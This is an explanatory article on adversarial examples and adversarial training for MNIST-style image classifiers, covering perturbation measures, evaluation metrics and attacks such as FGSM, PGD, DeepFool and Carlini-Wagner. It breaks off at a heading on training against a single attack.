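# Adversarial Examples and Diversity-Based Adversarial Training for Image Classifiers on MNIST-Style Data

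## Adversarial examples, MNIST and how attacks are measured

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, computed change so that a classifier mislabels it while a person would not. In an early example, from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, on 100 images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They then took a 3 that it labelled correctly and adjusted the grey levels step by step, each time in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for "3". The label soon switched to 7. The altered image only weakly resembled a 7, and a person would still read it as a 3.

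That experiment dates from 2013, but the paper went online in 2017. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), Biggio and colleagues and a team led by Christian Szegedy independently discovered an effective way to compute such inputs in 2013. Szegedy's team found them in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Researchers had already fooled linear spam filters in 2004.

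Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples paired with their correct labels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and also lowered the network's error on ordinary test images. Diversity-based adversarial training draws the examples from several attack methods, several kinds of change or several models, in the hope that the classifier will also resist attacks not used in training. Measurements of whether it does are easy to misread.

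### Scores, loss and gradient

The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A neural network turns the list into one score per class, called a logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the logits for an image $x$ as $Z(x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the largest probability becomes the label.

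Suppose a network with only three classes gives an image of a 3 the logits 4 for "3", 2 for "7" and 0 for "1". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, here about 0.14. If an attacker shifts the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 0, the probability of "3" drops to 0.44, the loss rises to 0.82 and the predicted label changes to "7".

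An attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to decide how to change the image. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. For a linear classifier such as the one that mislabelled the 3, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. A neural network's gradient varies from image to image and can be close to zero over wide regions. A near-zero gradient can stall an attack without making the classifier any safer, which is one form of gradient masking.

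### How large is a small change?

An attack might change a four-pixel image from (0.0, 0.9, 0.5, 1.0) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0), a difference of (+0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Four measures are commonly used, and the change has a different size under each.

| Measure | What it computes | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
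| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ0 | the number of pixels changed | 2 |

ℓ1 and ℓ2 are both cases of one formula,

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

with $p$ equal to 1 or 2, and ℓ∞ is its limit as $p$ grows. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen measure. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 the attacker may move every pixel by up to 0.3, yet the change in the table breaks the rule because one pixel moved by 0.4.

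On a real digit of 784 pixels, the measures give very different values for the same change. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a distance of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 8.4 in ℓ2 and about 235 in ℓ1. Biggio and colleagues limited their attack to an ℓ1 distance of about 19.6, enough to turn 19 pixels from black to white or to shift all 784 by 0.025. Small changes are enough to fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner used a separate attack for each measure, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, and fooled an ordinary MNIST network with an average change of 16 pixels in ℓ0, 1.76 in ℓ2 or 0.16 in ℓ∞.

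Whether a perturbation counts as small also depends on the images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that people can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, but that noise of 0.2 makes most images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, unrecognisable. At 0.5 the measure is no longer meaningful, because an attacker can turn any image solid grey and no classifier can do better than guess. The paper also reports that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. Changing every pixel by 0.3 produces an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, which is nearly as large, yet the digit may still be legible. None of these measures tracks human perception closely, and researchers use them mainly because they are exact.

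### The two datasets

MNIST dates from 1998 and holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. Its small size lets researchers try ideas quickly, which matters when training involves computing attacks repeatedly. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built Fashion-MNIST as a replacement with the same image size, split and number of classes, using product photographs from the online retailer Zalando. Its ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots.

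MNIST can make defences look stronger than they are because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of its pixels lie near 0 and another 8% near 1. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1) at a threshold of 0.5, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, or lower a white one only to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. Rounding therefore removes the attack from about nine pixels in ten, and it barely reduces accuracy because the digits are already almost black and white. A network can in principle learn something similar in training, without an explicit rounding step.

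*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) gives direct evidence that pixel values affect robustness, using adversarial training on altered versions of MNIST. On strictly black-and-white digits, accuracy under attack almost equalled accuracy on unattacked images. As the digits became smoother, with more intermediate greys, robustness became much harder to achieve, although accuracy on unattacked images dropped only slightly. A high score against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST may therefore depend a good deal on the dataset, and it is weak evidence of robustness on images with more grey.

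Rounding also creates a weakness that the ℓ∞ score does not measure. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) examines a model that thresholds its input and so resists ℓ∞ changes up to roughly 0.5. Some changes within that range make a person read a different digit, but the model confidently keeps the old label. For instance, a new stroke drawn at a grey level of 0.4 would be easy to see but would disappear on rounding. Partly for such reasons, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) judged in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the dataset was far from solved as a test of robustness, although ordinary accuracy on it had long since passed 99%. MNIST is still used to test robustness. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) sets out MNIST experiments on whether an attacker can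 exploit the thresholds by pushing pixels across them.

The clothing images in Fashion-MNIST are harder to classify than MNIST digits, even without an attacker. Xiao and colleagues ran the same methods on both datasets, and a support vector machine that classified 97.3% of the digits correctly was right on 89.7% of the clothing, making nearly four times as many errors. This may be because several classes look alike. Pullovers, coats, shirts and many T-shirts share the outline of a torso with two sleeves, and they differ in details such as a collar, a row of buttons or the texture of the cloth, which occupy few pixels at this resolution. Some of that detail is in the middle greys, so rounding pixels to black and white would probably discard information the classifier needs. Fashion-MNIST is therefore a useful check on any result from digits alone.

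### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target classifier's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another model, the source model, and then tries them on the target, often successfully. Biggio and colleagues tested both situations on detectors of malicious PDF files. Attacks computed on a stand-in model trained on only 100 samples succeeded almost as often as attacks with full knowledge of the target. In a gradient-free attack, the attacker needs no source model and instead sends altered images to the target and uses only its outputs.

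Carlini and colleagues argue that white-box attacks should be the standard test, although transfer and gradient-free attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a deployed system. A defender cannot count on keeping the method secret, and robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not vice versa.

Attacks also differ in their goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines two goals, writing $C(x^{adv})$ for the label that the classifier gives to the altered image and $y$ for the correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only when $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

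The choice of target label can decide whether an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. The attack succeeded on 100% of images when the target was the easiest wrong label for each image, 42% when it was a random wrong label, and 0% when it was the hardest. They set no limit on how much the attack could change an image, so these rates reflect the choice of label rather than a limit on the size of the change.

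### Accuracy and success rates

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. This is an upper limit on its accuracy against all changes within the budget, because no practical attack tries them all and a better attack can only lower the measured figure. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, so it is hard to interpret unless the goal is stated.

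Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly before an attack. For each image, the attacker picks one wrong label at random and tries to reach it within the budget. After the attack, 30 images have the chosen label, 45 have another wrong label and 25 still have the right one. The targeted success rate is 30%, but robust accuracy is 25%, since a 4 labelled as a 9 is an error even if the attacker's target was 8. Subtracting the targeted success rate from 100% gives 70%, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy because it counts the 45 images with other wrong labels as correct. Even 25% may be too high, because the attacker tried only one of the nine wrong labels on each image that kept its right label.

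Testing a defence only against targeted attacks can make it look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which proposed a defence for the large photograph collection ImageNet, reported robustness only against targeted attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) points out that resisting attacks aimed at random labels is a weaker property than resisting untargeted ones. It also shows that the defence lacked even this weaker property, since a stronger targeted attack produced the target label 98.6% of the time and left 0.6% of the images correctly labelled.

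Targeted attacks can give a reliable measure of robust accuracy if the tester tries every wrong label as the target and counts any misclassification as a failure. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) uses nine target labels per image, which covers every wrong label on MNIST. This can be stronger than a single untargeted attack. Untargeted attacks often lower the model's confidence in the right label, while targeted attacks often raise its confidence in a particular wrong one. Carlini and colleagues advise trying both.

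Even an untargeted success rate cannot simply be subtracted from 100% to get robust accuracy, because papers differ on which images they count. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compares 18 image classifiers on data other than MNIST, excludes images that a model mislabels before the attack. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 images right and an untargeted attack flips 38 of those 95, the success rate by this count is 40%, but robust accuracy is 57%, because the five original errors still count as errors.

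Results from several attacks can be combined as union accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack. One successful attack on an image is enough to count that image as a failure of the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image method, though they add that the result for the strongest single attack is often close to the combined result. How close depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same images. If a classifier labels 60 of 100 images correctly under one attack and 55 under another, union accuracy can range from 15%, when no image is misclassified under both attacks, to 55%, when every image misclassified under the first is also misclassified under the second. The average of the two scores is 57.5%, which is above this whole range.

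## How small pixel changes flip a label, and how to compute them

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear classifiers, which add up tiny changes over a very large number of pixels. Earlier explanations were based instead on overfitting, or on the irregular way a deep network's output might depend on its input. The linear explanation leads directly to the simplest attack.

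### The linear account

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results plus a constant $b$, so its score for an image $x$ is $w^\top x + b$. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the image, the score changes by $w^\top \eta$. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker raises the score most by changing every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

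An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight in a linear classifier has a size of 0.05, and an attacker changes each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction that works against the correct label. Each pixel shifts the score by 0.005, and together they shift it by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92, which flips the label if the correct one led by a margin of 2. If the attacker instead picks each direction at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The two changes are equally large in ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0, but the aligned one moves the score 28 times as far. This is why random noise rarely fools a classifier, even when a computed change of the same size easily does.

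An attacker can change a real digit less, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and about nine in ten MNIST pixels are already close to one of those limits. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the pixel values, roughly half of those pixels cannot move in the direction the attacker wants. This reduces the shift from 3.92 to about 2.2, which is still enough to overcome a margin of 2.

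Goodfellow and colleagues tested the aligned change on several MNIST classifiers with ε at 0.25. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A deep maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, mislabelled 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A method derived for linear models thus worked almost as well on a deep one. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε for a single image of a 4 and found that the logits changed along nearly straight segments. Carlini and Wagner later used a stronger attack and found that the target label's logit rose almost linearly along a straight path from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

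If random changes mostly cancel, training on them should do little for robustness. Consistent with this, maxout networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still mislabelled 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise.

The arithmetic shows how an attacker can exploit a set of weights, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit, even though a digit's broad strokes seem enough to identify it.

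### Predictive but fragile features

An answer to that question comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that ordinary training rewards a network for using them. A feature, in their definition, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For a two-class task with labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary images:

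$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this stricter condition is non-robust. The ordinary training loss treats robust and non-robust features the same, because it depends only on how well a feature predicts labels on unaltered images.

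The weighted sum in the linear example can be a non-robust feature. Suppose it averages +2 on 7s and −2 on 3s. It then predicts the label well, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower the average for 7s to −1.92. The linear account explains how small pixel changes add up to this reversal, and the fragile-features account adds a reason for the model to learn those weights.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, not MNIST digits. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong label for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network gave it that label, and stored the altered image with the wrong label. A person looking at the new training set would see dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. A new network trained only on this set still labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.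 The small changes must therefore have carried information that helps classify real images.

That figure probably overstates the evidence for the account slightly, because Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that had leaked into the altered images. A variant avoids this problem by giving every image in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, is labeled "cat". Any leaked dog shapes would then teach the network the wrong answer, yet it still reached 43.7% accuracy.

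Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way, without attacks. The new network had good accuracy on the normal test set both with and without an attack. When they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network, the resulting network had almost no robustness. Changing only the training data therefore changed how vulnerable a network became.

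Several research groups published responses, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the results. However, in one response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features and from which a network learns nothing of value, so fragile features cannot be the only cause. It is also unclear how much these features matter on MNIST, where nearly black-and-white pixels may leave less room for faint patterns than photographs do.

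### Overlapping features inside the network

Since 2025 several papers have tried to explain adversarial examples by how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that raising one feature also raises or lowers others. Interference stays small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural images never produce.

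Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy models, they showed that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only the second effect, so it is still unknown whether reducing superposition would make a full-sized network more robust.

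Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more exact test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small linear networks on an artificial task and made them represent many classes in fewer dimensions. They used the resulting overlaps to calculate the most damaging change to each input, then compared it with the change that a standard attack found. The two changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Attacks on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets also had the predicted structure.

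Stevinson and colleagues' formula for the most damaging change follows the difference between two classes' weights, traced back to the input, which is the linear account's rule for ℓ2. Their work therefore supports the linear description of the attack and adds an explanation for the weights' directions. They call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause. On MNIST there is little reason for the classes themselves to overlap. Carlini and Wagner's network, for example, had 200 units in its last hidden layer and only ten classes to separate, though features in its earlier layers might still overlap.

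*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its fragile features, so that it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. If the same holds for real images, the linear, fragile-features and superposition accounts are largely compatible. Fragile features would be worth learning, the network would store them in overlapping directions, and the attacker would add up small changes along those directions.

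### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack computed on one model can work on another even if the two are far from identical. For example, a second linear classifier might also have weights of size 0.05 and a margin of 2, but match the signs of the source model's weights on only 75% of the pixels. A quarter of the changes then push its score the wrong way and cancel another quarter, so a budget of 0.1 shifts the score by 1.96 instead of 3.92 and just fails to flip the label. A larger budget can make up for a poorer match between the models. With a budget of 0.3, the attack flips the label even if the signs agree on only 59% of the pixels.

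Goodfellow and colleagues expected such agreement because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. They tested this by giving adversarial digits computed on the maxout network to two simpler models, a nearly linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. The latter responds to distance from stored points and is much less linear. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and radial basis function networks. They also attacked a single member of an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, and the whole ensemble mislabelled 87.9% of the resulting images. An attack designed against all twelve raised this only to 91.1%.

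Similar weights do not explain transfer between models trained on ImageNet, according to later research described in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Ilyas and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that models share attacks because they learn the same fragile features from the data. They trained five network designs on mislabelled images computed with one source model. The source model's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. Stevinson and colleagues found a similar link in their artificial task, where the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more alike.

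If shared features matter, an attack should transfer poorly between a standard model and an adversarially trained one, because the two rely on different features. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports CIFAR-10 results that fit this prediction well. Its adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks computed on a standard copy of the network lowered that to about 86%, whereas attacks computed on a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks computed on adversarially trained models also transfer better in general, probably because they have to alter the broader, more recognisable parts of an object, which other models also use.

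Whether an adversarial example transfers between two models depends on the attack method as well as the features the models share. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists smoothness of the loss among the proposed causes of transfer, alongside similar gradients. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended strongly on the pairing of source and target. A shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust, since the tester may just have chosen an unsuitable source model.

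### FGSM: one step

FGSM applies the linear argument to any network. The attacker treats the loss $L$ as if it were linear near the image, so the gradient plays the part of the weights. For an untargeted attack on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the steps are:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$.
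4. Clip any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.

With a gradient of (0.8, −0.02, 0.3, 0) and ε at 0.1, the change is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, 0). The gradient is forty times smaller in magnitude at the second pixel than at the first, but both pixels move equally far because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately.

A targeted attack uses the target label $t$ instead and reverses the sign:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t)).$$

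The plus sign raises the loss for the correct label, and the minus sign lowers the loss for the target label. Using a plus sign with the target label would push the image away from the target.

FGSM needs only one gradient computation, which can be enough to fool an undefended network. It cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' standard MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4% at a budget of 0.3. The method fails when the gradient changes over the course of the step. If brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first 0.1 and lowers it after that, FGSM still brightens the pixel by the full 0.3.

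### I-FGSM and PGD: many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method, now often called I-FGSM. It starts at the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big),$$

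where α is the step size. After each step, the clipping returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and it also keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.3, a pixel that began at 0.5 can rise to 0.8 and no further, and one that began at 0.9 must stop at 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker again replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with a minus. Kurakin and colleagues used the targeted form to aim for the label that the network considered least likely, which on ImageNet produced errors such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

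Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a different point. "Projection" means moving a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the clipping described above. For an ℓ2 budget, if the change is longer than ε, the attacker scales it down to length ε. Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the budget, and they may run the attack several times from different points and keep the most damaging result. Their MNIST attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. PGD is also the standard attack used in adversarial training.

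FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD all look for a solution to the same problem,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

The allowed images form a box around the original, called the ℓ∞ ball, in which each pixel can differ from its original value by at most ε. FGSM moves from the centre to a corner of the box in one step, except that pixels with a zero gradient stay unchanged. I-FGSM takes several small steps from the centre, and PGD does the same from a random point in the box. A single I-FGSM step with α equal to ε is the same as FGSM. A classifier that labelled every image in the box correctly would resist all three methods. A training set that mixes the three contains examples found in different ways, but they are all the same type of perturbation.

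The extra steps gain nothing on the linear classifier because the signs of the gradient never change. All three methods finish at the same corner with the same shift of 3.92. The gap between one step and many therefore indicates how far a network is from linear inside the box. Carlini and Wagner measured that gap on an undefended MNIST network by searching for the smallest budget that worked. FGSM needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.22 to reach the easiest wrong label, and I-FGSM needed 0.14. I-FGSM also reached the hardest wrong label on every image, with an average change of 0.26, while FGSM never reached it.

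The differences were smaller but consistent against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. The last attack takes 2,000 gradient computations per image.

After enough restarts, adding more is unlikely to lower the score much. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, although the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture doesn't cover gradient-free attacks, which can find adversarial examples that PGD misses when a network's gradients are misleading.

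### DeepFool: the nearest boundary

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD fix a budget and try to do as much damage as possible within it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that alters the label at all. For a linear classifier with two classes the answer is exact. The boundary between the labels is a flat surface where the score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ equals zero, and the shortest way there runs straight along the weights:

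$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

In the running example, the weights have an ℓ2 length of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, so with a margin of 2, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 2 / 1.4 ≈ 1.43. The smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is the margin divided by the ℓ1 length of the weights, or 2 / 39.2 ≈ 0.051 per pixel. This is about half of the 0.1 budget assumed earlier, because that budget can change the score by 3.92, about twice the margin.

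Here the best ℓ2 change and the best ℓ∞ change are the same image, because all the weights have the same size. If half of the weights instead had size 0.09 and half had size 0.01, the average size would still be 0.05, so the best ℓ∞ change would still move every pixel by 0.051. The best ℓ2 change would move the heavily weighted pixels by 0.056 and the others by only 0.006, and its ℓ2 length would drop to 1.12. An attack built for one measure is therefore usually not the smallest in another.

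For a network with several classes, DeepFool repeats a linear approximation:

1. For each wrong label $k$, compute how far its logit trails that of the current label, $f'_k$, and the gradient of that difference, $w'_k$.
2. Choose the label whose approximate boundary is nearest, which is the one with the smallest $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$.
3. Move to that boundary by adding $|f'_k|\,w'_k / \|w'_k\|_2^2$ to the image.
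4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to step 1 from the new point.

At the end, DeepFool enlarges the total change by 2% so that the image lands just across the boundary. The label with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. If the score for "7" is 2 below the top score and the gradient of that gap has length 1.4, the boundary with "7" is 2/1.4, or about 1.43, away. If the score for "8" is 3 below and the gradient of its gap has length 3, the boundary with "8" is 1 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward "8". The attack is untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose the new label, and reversing a sign can't make it targeted.

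DeepFool usually takes fewer than three iterations. On a small convolutional MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 110 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 20 for FGSM and more than 4 seconds for the optimisation method of Szegedy's team. The average DeepFool change had 20% of the image's ℓ2 length, and the FGSM change had 100%. Part of that gap arose because they gave FGSM a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, while DeepFool found a separate minimum for each image. FGSM also limits the ℓ∞ size of its change, not the ℓ2 size. When they compared the methods in ℓ∞, the gap was smaller, at 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM.

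### Carlini-Wagner: distance against misclassification

DeepFool takes the shortest route at each step, which does not guarantee the shortest route overall. Carlini and Wagner treat the search as a single optimisation problem with two goals, a small change and a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

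With κ at 0, the term $g$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The weight $c$ sets the importance of changing the label relative to keeping the distance small. The attacker minimises this expression in both targeted and untargeted attacks, but in an untargeted attack $g$ measures how far the correct label's logit is above the highest wrong one. Carlini and Wagner instead carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original image.

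The linear example shows why the attack has to search for the weight $c$. Moving a distance $d$ along the classifier's weights reduces the margin from 2 to $2 - 1.4d$, so until the label flips, the attack minimises $d^2 + c\,(2 - 1.4d)$, which is smallest at $d = 0.7c$. With $c = 1$, the attack stops at a distance of 0.7 with a margin of 1.02 left. With $c = 2$, it stops at 1.4, just short of the boundary. With $c = 4$, it reaches the boundary at 1.43, the same distance as DeepFool. The smallest $c$ that reaches the boundary is about 2.04.

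A larger weight does no harm on a linear classifier. On a real network it makes the early steps chase the target label and neglect the distance, so the attack ends further from the original image. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes. The full procedure is therefore:

1. Replace each pixel with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh u + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $u$, so that no clipping is necessary.
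2. Pick a value of $c$ and run gradient descent on $u$.
3. If the attack reached the target, try a smaller $c$, and if it failed, try a larger one.
4. Return the closest successful image.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $g$. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, produced changes about a quarter larger on average than the logit-based version above. The gradient of cross-entropy towards another label is almost zero near an image that the network labels confidently, but it grows enormously towards the boundary, so no single weight works well in both places.

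Carlini and Wagner also built versions for other distance measures. The plain ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest pixel change, so the ℓ∞ version instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time excluding the pixel that contributed least from further changes. Some results labelled "CW" come from other attacks. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, use the label for PGD with a Carlini-Wagner loss and a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

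The constant κ controls how strongly the network must prefer the target. In the linear example, raising κ from 0 to 5 increases the distance from 1.43 to 5. A higher κ also makes adversarial examples more likely to transfer, meaning that they fool networks other than the one attacked. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at a κ of about 20. Against a network trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to block attacks, κ had to reach 40.

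### How the methods compare

No method transfers best in every case. Mądry and colleagues tested attacks computed on other networks, with a budget of 0.3, against their adversarially trained MNIST network, which labels 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. 40-step PGD did slightly more damage than FGSM when the source was a second copy of that network, lowering accuracy to 96.0% compared with 96.8%. FGSM did more damage when the source had a different design, lowering accuracy to 95.4% compared with 96.4%. These differences are small, but a defended target limits how large they can be. DeepFool images probably transfer less well than high-κ Carlini-Wagner images, because DeepFool stops just past the source model's boundary and another model's boundary may lie slightly further away.

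Except for PGD, the distortions in the table are Carlini and Wagner's averages on an undefended MNIST network, for the wrong label that is easiest to reach. The compute figures are the number of gradient computations per image.

| Method | What it bounds or minimises | Cost | Typical MNIST distortion | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Raises the loss within a fixed ℓ∞ budget | 1 | ℓ∞ 0.22 | Defended network: accuracy falls from 98.8% to 95.4–96.8% |
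| I-FGSM | Same budget, many steps from the original image | 1 per step | ℓ∞ 0.14 | Probably close to PGD |
| PGD | Same budget, many steps, usually from a random start | 40 for one run, 2,000 for 20 runs of 100 steps | Up to the full budget, often 0.3 | Defended network: accuracy falls from 98.8% to 95.7–96.4% |
| DeepFool | Minimises the distance to the nearest boundary, usually in ℓ2 | About 10 per round, usually under 3 rounds | ℓ2 2.11 | Probably weak, because it stops at the boundary |
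| Carlini-Wagner | Minimises distance plus a weighted misclassification term | Up to 200,000 (20 weights, 10,000 steps each) | ℓ2 1.36, or ℓ∞ 0.13 in the ℓ∞ version | Undefended networks: close to 100% success at κ ≈ 20, with larger changes |

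## Training against a single attack

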